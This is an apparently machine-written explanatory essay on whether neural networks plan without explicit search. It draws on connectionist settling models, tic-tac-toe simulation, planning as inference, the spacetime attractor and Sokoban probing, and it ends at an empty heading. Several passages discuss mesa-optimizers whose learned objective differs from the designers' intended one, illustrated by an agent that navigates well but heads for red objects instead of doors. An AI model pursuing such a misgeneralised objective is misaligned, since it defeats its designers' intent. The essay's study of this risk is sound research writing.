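# Can a pattern-completing network plan without an explicit search procedure?

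## The question and the terms it needs

Planning is deciding what to do by considering what would happen if you did it. Computers have long been able to plan because programmers told them how. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a routine that plays out many possible continuations, averages their results and explores the promising ones further. Its designers wrote that routine by hand and ran it around a neural network that suggests which moves to consider. An explicit search procedure is a routine of this kind, run around or inside a model.

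Most neural networks have no built-in search procedure. A network is a large set of simple units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strength of those connections (the weights) until the network does well at a task, such as predicting the next word of a text or earning reward in a game. Yet some networks act as if they had thought ahead, even though nobody gave them a planning routine. When the 14-billion-weight version of the language model Qwen-3 is given a sentence that begins "Someone who handles financial records is", it continues with "an", which is correct only because the next word will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that activity representing "accountant" was already present in the model before it wrote "an", and that switching this activity off made "an" less likely. Another network, which learned the box-pushing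 puzzle Sokoban from reward alone, forms routes for its boxes many moves ahead and revises them as it plays. Researchers disagree about what is happening in such cases, partly because different groups use the same words differently.

### How the networks work

Pattern completion means recovering a whole pattern of activity from part of it, using regularities stored in a network's connections. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues (1986) built a small network with one unit for each of 40 possible features of a room, such as having a sofa, having an oven or being large. They asked two people to describe imagined rooms, such as kitchens, offices and bathrooms, and set the connections so that features that usually occur together excite each other and features that rarely do suppress each other. Then they switched on "oven", along with "ceiling" to mark that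 the subject was rooms, and let the units act on one another. The unit for a coffee cup came on faintly, followed by those for a sink and a refrigerator. The unit for a small room also came on, and the network settled on a complete kitchen.

This repeated local updating is called settling, or relaxation. The resting state is an attractor, a stable state toward which the network's activity moves from nearby states. The physicist John Hopfield, whose 1982 network restores smudged or half-erased images, compared settling to a ball rolling into the nearest valley. The Nobel Prize's background essay *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) explains that his network checks its nodes one at a time and flips any node whose flipping lowers a quantity called energy, until no flip would lower it further. A network can have far fewer attractors than possible states. Forty on-or-off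 units allow 2<sup>40</sup> combinations, about a trillion, but when Rumelhart and colleagues started the room network from a single descriptor, it always ended in one of five states, one for each type of room.

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. A language model performs one for each word or word fragment it writes. The architecture determines what can happen within a pass. A recurrent network feeds its own activity back into itself, so it can apply the same connections to a problem repeatedly. The Sokoban network, for example, runs its three layers three times before each move and carries the resulting state into the next move. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes information through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights.

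NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, drew two consequences from this for transformers. A single prediction has a hard cap on its number of sequential steps, and training has to build a subroutine separately in every layer that uses it. Both make it harder to list alternatives one by one, because the number of alternatives grows fast. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, put the number of possible sequences at K<sup>N</sup> for N decisions with K options each, so ten moves in four directions already give more than a million. Settling also suits a recurrent network better than a transformer, because a recurrent network can repeat its updates until nothing changes.

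Model-free reinforcement learning trains a network by reward without giving it a model of its environment or a planning routine. The Sokoban network gained a point for each box it pushed onto a target, lost a point for pushing a box off again, and lost a small amount for every step. It was not given the rules by which boxes move. Cognitive scientists use "model-free" differently, to describe a way of deciding. As Kuperwajs and colleagues describe it, a model-free system relies on how the same or similar situations turned out before, while a model-based system simulates consequences and can therefore find good actions in situations it has never met. In machine learning, the term means only that the designers did not supply a model or a planning routine. The network may still have learned a working model of the environment in its weights, and one has to look inside it to find out.

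### How researchers look inside

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. If *h* lists how active the units in some part of the network are, the probe computes a weighted sum *w<sub>k</sub>* · *h* + *b<sub>k</sub>* for each possible answer *k* and picks the answer with the highest sum. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained such probes on language models completing rhyming couplets. In the larger models, the probes could read much about the coming rhyme at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

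The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one might compute the plan itself instead of finding it in the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem differently. Its decoder predicts an agent's whole plan from activations recorded before and after the agent reasons. The decoder outputs all the actions at once, so it cannot use its early predictions to construct the later ones.

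Even a clean probe reading doesn't prove that a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but the model needs no plan to produce them. More generally, a network can contain information that has no effect on its output.

Researchers therefore use causal interventions, which change a network's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. Ma and Rui copied the activity at the line break from a run with one rhyme into a run with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights, up to 63 percent of second lines then ended on the transplanted rhyme. In every other model they tested, including one with 70 billion weights, the swap had almost no effect. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line, even where the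 probe at the line break worked well.

### Planning, search and mesa-optimization

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies the Sokoban network. Planning in reinforcement learning usually means consulting an explicit model of the world, which a model-free agent lacks by definition. The paper therefore counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. A plan is a sequence of possible future actions, and the agent may predict consequences by any means.

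Bush and colleagues regard this as very close to what neuroscientists and classical AI researchers mean by planning. It fits a common definition in neuroscience, which is selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. The match with classical AI seems looser than they suggest. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal, but the three conditions don't require an agent to consider more than one plan. A network that produces a single route, detects that a wall blocks it and bends the route around the wall would meet them.

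Search, as Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define it, asks for more: the system must generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. They keep this apart from what they call a causally represented plan. Let *z<sub>t</sub>* be the network's internal state now and *s<sub>k</sub>* some later state of the puzzle. The network causally represents its plan if a simple model *m*, such as a linear probe, can predict the action it will take there,

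*a<sub>k</sub>* ≈ *m*(*z<sub>t</sub>*, *s<sub>k</sub>*),

and if this still holds after an experimenter edits *z<sub>t</sub>*, so that changing the plan the probe reads also changes what the network does. A network can pass that test without searching at all. Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained their own Sokoban network of the same design, in fact report strong evidence for the plan and very little for the search.

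Their definition of search is demanding and could miss cases. NicholasKees and janus point out that people often search over constraints instead of solutions. A chess player, for example, looks for threats because any good plan will have to deal with them. Someone who looked inside such a player for a list of candidate move sequences might find none. But a looser definition can include too much. The same essay considers a measure by which any process that narrows 2<sup>N</sup> possibilities down to one performs N bits of optimization. By that measure, the room network, which settles on one kitchen out of 2<sup>40</sup> states, performs about 40 bits without ever comparing two rooms. An image classifier also narrows a huge range of inputs to a single label, and few people worry that it is searching.

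The third term, mesa-optimizer, comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is called its mesa-objective. The programmers don't write the mesa-objective themselves. Training keeps whatever objective led to good scores, and this may differ from the one the programmers set.

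Outward behaviour cannot show whether a system meets this definition, which requires both search and a stored objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and a designer chose it for that reason, but it contains no search process. The route-bending network described above might meet neither requirement and still plan by the standard of Bush and colleagues. Hubinger and colleagues knew they had tied their worry to a particular mechanism. They are ultimately concerned about a system that pushes coherently toward an unsafe objective, and they admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

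### Having a plan, making it, and what it is for

Arguments about planning networks often treat three questions as one: whether the network holds a plan, how it produced the plan, and whose goal the plan serves. Suppose a probe decodes a ten-step route from a maze-running network, and editing that route changes where the network goes. This would show that the network holds a plan, but not how it produced the plan or whose goal the plan serves. The network may have compared several routes, settled into one, or recalled a nearly identical maze from training. It may be heading for the exit, as its designers intended, or for some feature that exits happened to have during training.

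There are three competing views of how plans arise. The settling view is that deliberation is repeated pattern completion. Rumelhart and colleagues proposed that the network settles on an interpretation, feeds it back in and settles again. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the prefrontal cortex fills in a whole trajectory from its start and its goal. The learned-search view is that training should produce a routine that generates candidate plans and compares them, since one such routine can serve many different tasks. The stored-response view is that training has already left the answers in the weights, as what NicholasKees and janus call "a giant bag of heuristics", so the network computes little when it acts. One network may well do some of each.

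Which view is right may make no practical difference when conditions resemble those of training, but it should matter in new situations. Stored responses should fail where training offered nothing similar. Jensen and colleagues note that search adapts easily to new environments but is slow. Settling is fast where the network's connections already encode the structure of the environment. A settling network of their kind should still work when the goal moves in a familiar maze, because it receives the goal as an input. If the walls move, however, its connections will no longer match the maze unless it can switch to a different map. Jensen and colleagues found a mechanism for such switching in networks they trained across different layouts.

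The view one takes also affects which failures to expect. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent whose training mazes all had red doors, placed in a maze where the doors are blue and various other objects are red. A network that had stored turns would probably get lost. One that searches for a way to a door would find the blue one. But if training had left it with the objective of reaching red things, it would navigate the new maze just as competently and stop at a red object instead of the door.

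## Thinking as a chain of settled states

Networks that settle are good at things people do at a glance, such as recognising a word or guessing what else is in a room with an oven. Much human thought is slower and goes in steps over seconds or minutes, as when someone does long multiplication or works out how an opponent will answer a move. Rumelhart and colleagues, who built the room network, tried to explain this slower thought without adding a separate reasoning device. On their account, the network settles once for each step, and it can prompt the next step by acting on the world or by simulating the result of an action.

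### Why settling finds an answer

In these networks each unit stands for a hypothesis, and the weight between two units is positive if their hypotheses support each other and negative if they conflict. Each unit *j* has an activation *a<sub>j</sub>* between 0 and 1. To update it, the network adds up everything that bears on it:

*net<sub>j</sub>* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w<sub>ij</sub>* *a<sub>i</sub>* + *input<sub>j</sub>*

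Here *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight between units *i* and *j*, and *input<sub>j</sub>* is evidence from outside. A positive total moves the unit toward 1, and any other total moves it toward 0 or leaves it where it is:

*a<sub>j</sub>* becomes *a<sub>j</sub>* + *net<sub>j</sub>* (1 − *a<sub>j</sub>*) if *net<sub>j</sub>* > 0, and *a<sub>j</sub>* + *net<sub>j</sub>* *a<sub>j</sub>* otherwise.

The rule is entirely local, since a unit responds only to the units connected to it. Yet these small adjustments improve a measure of the whole network's state, which Rumelhart and colleagues call its goodness of fit:

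*G* = Σ<sub>i<j</sub> *w<sub>ij</sub>* *a<sub>i</sub>* *a<sub>j</sub>* + Σ<sub>i</sub> *input<sub>i</sub>* *a<sub>i</sub>*

The first sum runs over pairs of units. A pair with a positive weight adds most to *G* when both units are fully on, and a pair with a negative weight lowers *G* least when at least one is off. The terms that contain *a<sub>j</sub>* sum to *a<sub>j</sub>* × *net<sub>j</sub>*, so if the other units stay fixed, changing *a<sub>j</sub>* by a small amount *d* changes *G* by *d* × *net<sub>j</sub>*. Under the update rule, any nonzero *d* has the same sign as *net<sub>j</sub>*, so no local update can lower *G*.

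This is Hopfield's 1982 result with the sign reversed, because his energy is −*G*. It requires that the weight from *i* to *j* equal the weight from *j* to *i*, and that the units update one at a time. If two units that inhibit each other updated at the same time, each might switch on because the other was still off, and *G* could fall.

The 1986 chapter illustrates the climb with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a wire cube that people see as facing either left or right. The network has 16 units, one for each of the eight corners under each of the two readings. A unit might stand for the hypothesis that a particular corner is the lower left corner of the front face. Each unit has positive connections to the three neighbouring corners in the same reading and negative connections to two rivals in the other reading. One rival labels the same corner differently, and the other gives the same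 label to a different corner. The input from two active rivals exactly cancels the input from three active neighbours, and the drawing gives every unit a small positive input.

Weights of 2 for support and −3 for conflict have the required ratio, and an input of 0.1 to each unit is enough. With every unit off, *G* is 0. With all 16 on, the support and conflict cancel, leaving only the input, so *G* is 1.6. With one complete reading on and the other off, the cube's twelve edges contribute 2 each and the input adds 0.8, so *G* is 24.8. The network reaches this state without comparing the totals. The first unit to update comes on because nothing yet opposes it. It then supports its neighbours and suppresses its rivals, so later updates tend to favour the same reading until one reading is complete.

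The network had 65,536 possible on-off states but reached only two of them when the input was weak. Strong input occasionally produced a third, an impossible cube with two front faces, which is a lower peak of *G*. The network stayed there because any single change would lower *G*. Settling this way finds a good answer near the starting point but can miss a better one elsewhere.

### How one settled state leads to the next

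A set of units can hold only one pattern at a time. Rumelhart and colleagues attributed step-by-step thought to this limit. They guessed that settling takes a few tenths of a second and that the resulting state lasts about half a second. On that estimate, anything a person does in under half a second is essentially one parallel process, and anything that takes several seconds is a series of stable states. They suggested that the contents of consciousness are this series, with each state an interpretation of the current input.

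A settled network stays in the same state until its input changes, which makes it hard to explain how one thought leads to the next. The input often changes on its own, as it does for someone watching a film. People also change their input by acting. A settled state can specify an action, the action changes the situation, and the new situation moves the network to a new state. A network connected to a game board in this way could play a whole game, though it would only react to the current position.

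Rumelhart and colleagues added a second network so that the system could do more than react. The first network takes in a situation and settles on an action. The second takes in an action and settles on a prediction of the situation that would follow. Ordinarily, these predictions serve as expectations about what is coming. If they replace input from the senses, the first network responds to an imagined situation, the second predicts the result, and the pair can continue without contact with the world. They call this mental simulation. They thought it might also explain why people get better at complex movements by practising them in their heads, since a network could learn from imagined consequences as it does from real ones.

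### An imagined game of tic-tac-toe

They built such a pair for tic-tac-toe. The network that chooses moves has 67 units. Eighteen represent the board, nine for the player's pieces and nine for the opponent's. Nine response units represent the possible moves. The remaining 40 are line detectors, five for each of the eight ways to get three in a row. Of each five, one responds when the line is empty, one when it holds only a single piece of the player's, and one when it holds only a single piece of the opponent's. The fourth responds when the player has two pieces in the line and could complete it, and the fifth when the opponent does.

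Every active detector excites the response units for the squares on its line. Detectors for two pieces excite them most strongly, because a move there wins the game or prevents a loss. Each occupied square shuts off its own response unit, and the nine response units inhibit one another, so the one with the most support normally suppresses the others. On an empty board, only the empty-line detectors are active. The centre lies on four lines, a corner on three and an edge square on two, and the network usually opens in the centre.

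In one run the player had a piece in the centre and the opponent had the two upper corners. The experimenters held the board units fixed, switched all the other units off and recorded the activity after every 50 updates. The detectors for the empty bottom row, the player's lone piece in the middle row and the opponent's pair in the top row were among the first to become active. As the detector for the pair became more active, the activity of the response unit for the top middle square rose even faster, until it passed the threshold for a decision and the network blocked the opponent's row.

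For the imagined game, Rumelhart and colleagues made a second copy of the network and swapped its two sets of board units, so that the copy treated the opponent's pieces as its own. The two networks then played a full game, with each network's move becoming part of the other's input. The simulated opponent replied poorly to the opening, and the first network exploited the mistake and won.

The demonstration shows that two settling networks can produce a coherent sequence of future moves without a routine that lists the alternatives. It falls short of planning even by the fairly loose standard of Bush and colleagues, because the network settled on its opening move before the simulation had reached any consequences, and the imagined victory did not affect that choice. The victory would have been a poor guide anyway, because it depended on a mistake by the imagined opponent that a real opponent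 might not make. Such mistakes occur because updates happen in random order, so the weaker of two moves with similar support is sometimes selected.

To choose a move by simulation, the system would have to play out one opening, keep the result, return to the starting position, try another opening and compare the results. Rumelhart and colleagues write that a mental model would let people judge the consequences of their actions, which seems to require something like this, but they built no mechanism for it. The closest thing in the network is the competition among the nine response units, which selects among alternatives but ranks them by features of the present board, not by how the game would go.

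The designers also built knowledge into the competition by hand. They decided that lines matter, which five conditions to detect and how urgent each one is. Much of that could be written as a short list of instructions: win if you can, otherwise block, otherwise extend a promising line. The network therefore does not show that training would produce the right detectors, or that the method would work where good moves are harder to recognise from the look of the board. The authors thought chess and checkers were possible in principle with "rather more effort". They also called their account of sequential thought "highly speculative" and not tied to any particular model, although the tic-tac-toe pair was meant to make it more concrete.

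### Paper, inner speech and goals

If the brain works by settling rather than by applying rules of logic, it is puzzling that people can do logic and mathematics. Rumelhart and colleagues answered that people turn hard problems into a series of easy perceptual ones, usually with the help of something outside their heads. Hardly anyone can see the answer to 343 times 822 at a glance, but someone who writes one number under the other can see that the first step is 2 times 3, and that a 6 goes underneath. Seeing the 6 on the page then prompts the next step. Each cycle is one act of pattern completion, and the paper holds the intermediate results between cycles.

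People can then learn to imagine the paper instead of writing on it. The chapter gives the example of a syllogism with the premises "all A are B" and "no C are B". One can draw a circle for A inside a larger circle for B, put a circle for C outside both, and see that no A are C. With practice, one can picture the circles instead of drawing them. On this account, mental arithmetic and mental logic derive from skills people first learned with external symbols.

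External symbols also let a person go back to an intermediate step on the page, read it in a new way and find a better continuation, an ability the tic-tac-toe simulation lacked. The page preserves the abandoned line of work while the network settles on something else, which a single set of units could not do. Rumelhart and colleagues mention going back in this way only briefly, but it is the closest their proposal comes to search. They admit that inventing a new notation may take a kind of abstract thinking that their account leaves out, but point out that most people get their notations from their culture.

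Language gives the network another way to supply its own input. A network could take in a sentence and settle on both an interpretation and a reply. Two people with such networks could hold a conversation, and one person with a mental model of somebody else could hold an imaginary argument. In the simplest case, a single network produces sentences and responds to them, which the authors compare with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's view of inner speech. A sentence expresses only part of the interpretation behind it and emphasises that part when it returns as input, so the words a person picks for one thought affect the next. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering have a similar loop.

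The chapter gives goals only two short paragraphs. The same scene does not always lead a person to the same action, so something besides the scene must affect how the network settles. Rumelhart and colleagues propose that a goal is itself a pattern of activation, supplied as another input, and that a network could learn to produce patterns for subgoals in response to a larger goal and a situation. If they are right, changing the goal pattern alone should redirect the whole chain of thought. Their tic-tac-toe network does not test this because it has no goal units. Its tendency to win comes from its connection strengths, which would have to change for it to play to lose.

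### Can settling follow rules?

The best-known objection came from Fodor and Pylyshyn, who defended the classical view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols according to rules. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they argued that a settling network merely finds the output most strongly associated with its input. A classical machine can have a rule that turns any expression of the form "P and Q" into "P". Because the rule responds to the expression's form, it works for statements the machine has never processed. In a network, the step from "A and B" to "A" depends on a connection between two patterns, and training could create that connection without creating the one from "C and D" to "C".

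Human thought does not have gaps of this kind. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity, and they explain it by saying that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. Likewise, someone who can plan to put a cup on a book can also plan to put the book on the cup. Their view also suggests another reading of the multiplication example. They regard pencil and paper as extra memory for a system that already has the rules, whereas Rumelhart and colleagues think the paper makes the step-by-step process possible.

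Smolensky (1988), who co-wrote the chapter, argued in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that the objection applies only to networks in which a single unit stands for a whole concept. When a concept is a pattern over many units, the pattern can have parts. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern that includes features such as hot liquid, brown liquid and a burnt smell, and this serves as the network's representation of coffee. The representation is approximate, because it also includes brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting from a can of coffee would give a somewhat different pattern, but Smolensky held that the versions have enough in common for the network to treat them alike.

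Smolensky also described how a settling network could follow explicit rules. The network memorises each rule, in the form "if this condition holds, do that", as a single pattern. When the condition arises, the network completes the rest of the pattern and carries out the action it describes. The process is sequential because the network retrieves one rule at a time. With practice, the connections come to lead straight from situation to action before the slower retrieval can start, so what was deliberation becomes a stored response. For a task such as proving a theorem, Smolensky imagined intuition proposing the steps and rules checking them, in place of a serial search through all the available steps.

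He had a small working example of reasoning by settling, a network that answers questions about an electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if one resistor increases. Its units change hundreds of times before it reaches an answer, and parts of the answer become fixed one after another, in essentially the order in which a rule-based program would derive them. The updates are partly random, which lets the network leave a low peak that would have trapped the Necker cube network, and the randomness gradually falls to zero. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network is certain to reach the correct answer. With less time it makes more mistakes, and with contradictory information it satisfies as many of the circuit laws as it can. So an orderly series of inferences doesn't show that a system is applying rules one by one. As in tic-tac-toe, though, the designers built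 in the knowledge.

Smolensky's coffee example shows that patterns can have recognisable parts, but systematicity also requires the network to use those parts in the same way wherever they occur. He conceded that it was "far from clear" whether such networks had enough power for high-level thought, and that most existing ones could not interpret rules. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked many attempts to build structured representations into networks. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was still generally unclear whether the models proposed since 1988 met the challenge.

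Present-day language models are networks, and they easily handle both sentences about John and the girl, so the objection is now much weaker as a claim about what networks can do. It still matters to the question of how they do it, because Fodor and Pylyshyn always allowed that a network might implement a symbol system. A network that reasons systematically may do so by settling, or it may have learned something closer to rules.

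### Margolis and the risk of explaining too much

Howard Margolis extended the idea to human judgment in *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1987). He held that rule-following reduces to pattern recognition. Bechtel and Abrahamsen call his proposal "cognition as sequential pattern recognition" in *Connectionism and the Mind* (2002). Its basic operation is "jumping", which means reaching an interpretation after processing only some of the cues. Margolis arranged mental abilities on a ladder from simple feedback, as when a moth flies toward a light, through pattern recognition, learning, choice, judgment and reasoning to calculation. On this ladder, reasoning is judgment with language added, and no step needs a radically new kind of machinery.

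Margolis used jumping to explain mistakes. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most rate her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which cannot be right. Margolis thought they had jumped to a different question, which description is more believable, and answered it sensibly. He predicted that the error would disappear if people were asked which statement they would bet on to win ten dollars, but he reported no results.

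Dominic Massaro, who reviewed the book, found a problem in Margolis's treatment of another puzzle, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Margolis could describe a real-life situation that would justify any choice of cards, so his account ruled nothing out. The settling view of planning runs the same risk, because whatever someone decides, one can say afterwards that they settled on it. Rumelhart and colleagues avoided this in tic-tac-toe by specifying every unit and connection, so that anyone could check which move the network would favour and why.

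## Planning by filling in a whole trajectory

The tic-tac-toe networks chose each move before imagining what followed it. A network that represented every future step at once would not have this limitation, because a goal at the end could affect the first step while the network was still settling. The most developed model of this kind is the spacetime attractor, which Jensen and colleagues published in eLife in October 2026 as a theory of the brain's prefrontal cortex.

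### Planning as inference

The theory builds on an older idea called planning as inference, in which a planner treats a good outcome as already observed and infers which future states and actions would have led to it. If a woman left home at noon and reached the airport at one, she was probably on the motorway at half past twelve. If she is still at home and wants to reach the airport by one, the same inference gives her a plan.

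To make this precise, let *R<sub>t</sub>* be the reward at step *t* of a path. For each step, one invents an observation meaning "this step went well" and makes its probability proportional to e<sup>*βR<sub>t</sub>*</sup>, where *β* sets how much reward matters. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a path on the assumption that every step went well:

*p*(path | success) ∝ *p*(path) × e<sup>*β*(*R*<sub>0</sub> + *R*<sub>1</sub> + … + *R<sub>T</sub>*)</sup>

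The first factor is the path's probability ignoring the goal, which is zero for any path through a wall. The second factor favours paths with a high total reward. The standard forward-backward algorithm finds the probability of being at each place at each step without listing the paths. It works forward from the start to add up the ways of reaching each place, works backward from the end to add up the ways of continuing from there, and multiplies the two sums.

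The term covers several different computations. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku (2024) found that researchers use it inconsistently and that the usual versions suit only environments with little randomness. With *β* set to 1, for example, the formula gives a certain reward of 2 a weight of e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, but gives a one-in-ten chance of 10 a weight of about 2,200, even though that bet is worth only 1 on average. The formula overvalues the bet because the calculation starts from the assumption that things went well, which amounts to counting on good luck. Jensen and colleagues avoid the problem by using only environments in which each action has one definite result.

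### One population for each future step

Jensen and colleagues based their model's layout on recordings of mice and monkeys carrying out a sequence of actions from memory. Different groups of prefrontal neurons represented different steps of the sequence at the same time. The researchers propose that the same arrangement could also work out a sequence the animal has never been shown. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* presents a parallel model that also derives this simultaneous activity from inference about actions and goals.

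The spacetime attractor has one population of units for each future step, and each population has one unit for each place. A unit might stand for being at the bakery three moves from now. Units in successive populations excite each other if the agent can get from one place to the other in a single move, so the connections between populations form a map of the environment. Units within a population inhibit each other, because the agent can be in only one place at a time. The agent's current location fixes the activity of the first population. The later populations receive reward as input, and this input can differ from step to step. For someone with a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket in four, one population would receive reward for the restaurant and a later one for the cinema.

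Let *r<sub>δi</sub>* be the activity of the unit for being at place *i* after *δ* moves, and let *A<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if the agent can move from place *j* to place *i* and 0 otherwise. When the network has settled, its activity satisfies

*r<sub>δi</sub>* ∝ e<sup>*βR<sub>δi</sub>*</sup> × (Σ<sub>j</sub> *A<sub>ij</sub>* *r*<sub>*δ*−1,*j*</sub>) × (Σ<sub>k</sub> *A<sub>ki</sub>* *r*<sub>*δ*+1,*k*</sub>)

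with the activities in each population scaled to add up to 1. The first factor is the reward for being at that place at that time. The second measures how strongly the previous population supports places that lead to *i*, and the third how strongly the next population supports places that *i* leads to. Because the factors multiply, a rewarding place gets almost no activity if the agent could not get there in time. Jensen and colleagues arrived at this form by letting each population reduce the mismatch between its own activity and the exact inference, a local improvement comparable to the room network's climb in goodness of fit.

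In a small example that can be worked by hand, three places lie in a row and an agent starts at place 1. It has two moves, and on each it can go to a neighbouring place or stay where it is. Being at place 3 after the second move has a reward factor of e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.39, and everything else has a factor of 1. At first, the activity at both future steps is a third on each place.

The first update is to step 1. The agent cannot reach place 3 in one move, so that unit goes to zero. Place 1 leads to places 1 and 2, whose activities at step 2 total 2/3, while place 2 leads to all three places, whose activities total 1. After scaling, place 2 has an activity of 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.60. The next update is to step 2, which has no later step to support it. The agent can reach places 1 and 2 from either of the places available at step 1, so each scores 1. It can reach place 3 only from place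 2, so place 3 scores 7.39 × 0.60 = 4.43, which is 0.69 after scaling. Back at step 1, place 1 now leads to only 0.31 of the activity at step 2, so place 2 rises to 1 / 1.31 = 0.76.

| | Place 2 at step 1 | Place 3 at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After one round | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| After two rounds | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| After three rounds | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Settled | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Exact inference | 0.82 | 0.65 |

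The exact figures come from listing the five allowed paths. Four have a weight of 1, and the path to place 3 has a weight of 7.39. The three paths through place 2 together have 9.39 of the total weight of 11.39, or 0.82. The settled network comes close to this but assigns too high a probability to the goal. The reward at place 3 raises the activity for place 2 at the step before, which then supports place 3 as though it were independent evidence. The error does no harm here, since the agent reads off the most active place at step 1 and correctly moves to place 2. The simulations in the paper mostly use much stronger rewards. In one task the goal's factor is about 49,000 times that of any other place, so the network settles almost completely on one path.

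### Two routes to the same goal

When two routes are equally good, the spacetime attractor settles on one, whereas exact inference would give each a probability of one half. The network multiplies the support that a step in the middle of a route receives from the steps on either side. If one route leads by 0.6 to 0.4 on both sides, the products are 0.36 and 0.16, which gives that route a lead of about 69 to 31 at the middle step. The lead then spreads along the route. Settling on one route is useful because an even mixture could combine the beginning of one with the end of the other. In 1,000 noisy runs from an even start, Jensen and colleagues found no strong bias toward either route.

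When one route was shorter, the network reliably settled on it. But starting it with activity at step 2 concentrated on a place along the longer route made it settle on that route instead. As with the impossible Necker cube, the starting point can trap the network in an inferior state.

People may resolve such choices similarly. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants ranked a set of items and then made a series of choices among them in a branching structure. The participants' behaviour fitted a model in which whole paths compete, each gathering noisy evidence until one crosses a threshold. This supports competition among paths but doesn't show that the brain uses this particular circuit.

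### Four tasks, from a fixed goal to a changing landscape

Jensen and colleagues compared the model with two simpler ones on a four-by-four grid with walls and up to six moves. Temporal-difference learning keeps a value for each place and gradually passes value back from rewarded places to those that lead to them. The successor representation stores, for each starting place, how often an agent can expect to visit every other place, and combines this with the current rewards. They scored each model by how often its first move was the best one.

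In the first task the goal was always in the same place, and all three models could solve it. In the second the goal changed between trials, and temporal-difference learning failed because its stored values were out of date. In the third the goal moved during the trial and the agent had to intercept it. The successor representation failed here because it averages over time, so it encodes which places the agent will tend to visit but not when. In the fourth, every place had a random reward between −1 and +1 at every moment, and an agent sometimes had to accept a negative reward to collect more later. Only the spacetime attractor handled the last two tasks well.

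The comparison is partly between representations. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler models would do better if they also treated the same place at different times as different states. They expect a successor representation of that kind to cope with a moving goal. It might still struggle with the reward landscape, because it judges a place by what would happen if the agent wandered at random afterwards. A rewarding place surrounded by losses would look bad even if a careful agent could avoid the losses.

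### What networks learn without being given the design

A hand-built network shows only that a mechanism can work. The more important evidence for the settling view comes from Jensen and colleagues, who trained ordinary recurrent networks with 800 units on the reward landscape to output the best next action. The training objective did not require the networks to represent later steps, and it penalised large weights and high activity.

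Linear probes could nevertheless read the agent's future locations from the networks' activity before the first move. The researchers tested each probe on a starting place they had left out of its training, so it could not rely on associating starting places with usual destinations. A probe trained to read the location two moves ahead also worked at other times in the trial. As the agent acted, the plan moved forward through the populations, so a location first represented as three moves away was later represented as two moves away.

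The connections also resembled the hand-built ones. Jensen and colleagues identified the directions of activity that stood for each place at each step and measured how strongly each direction drove the next. The weights between successive steps had a correlation of 0.91 with the map of the maze, compared with 0.72 for control maps. The control correlation is high, presumably because mazes on the same small grid share many connections, so the difference between the two matters more than the 0.91 alone.

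They then stimulated the activity for one place on a slightly worse route. Weak stimulation had no lasting effect, but strong stimulation switched the entire plan to that route, including steps they had not stimulated. When the stimulation ended, the trained network returned to the better route while the hand-built network stayed on the worse one, so training had made the network less likely to get stuck. Disturbing one step of its plan also changes the others in the way the map requires, which shows that the activity representing the plan helps to shape it and doesn't only let an observer read it.

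Networks trained on tasks with a moving goal, or with a goal fixed within each trial, did not reliably develop this code for the future. They tended to represent whether the agent would visit a place at some point, but not when. These solutions used less activity and smaller weights, but failed on the reward landscape. Networks with fewer than about 300 units also failed to develop the full code and performed worse on the landscape. Training therefore produced a whole-trajectory planner when the network had enough units and the timing of rewards varied enough to make solutions without timing fail, but not on every task that involved the future.

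The networks learned by imitating an optimal agent, so this result may not extend to networks trained in other ways. Jensen and colleagues expect that learning from reward would give similar results, but they did not test this. The Sokoban network offers some independent support because it learned from reward alone and has a similar mechanism.

Networks trained on a different maze in every trial handled moving walls by representing moves between places instead of places alone. Each wall inhibited the moves that would pass through it, which left a working map of the current maze without any change to the weights. The network must still have learned all the possible moves beforehand.

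### Objections from the reviewers

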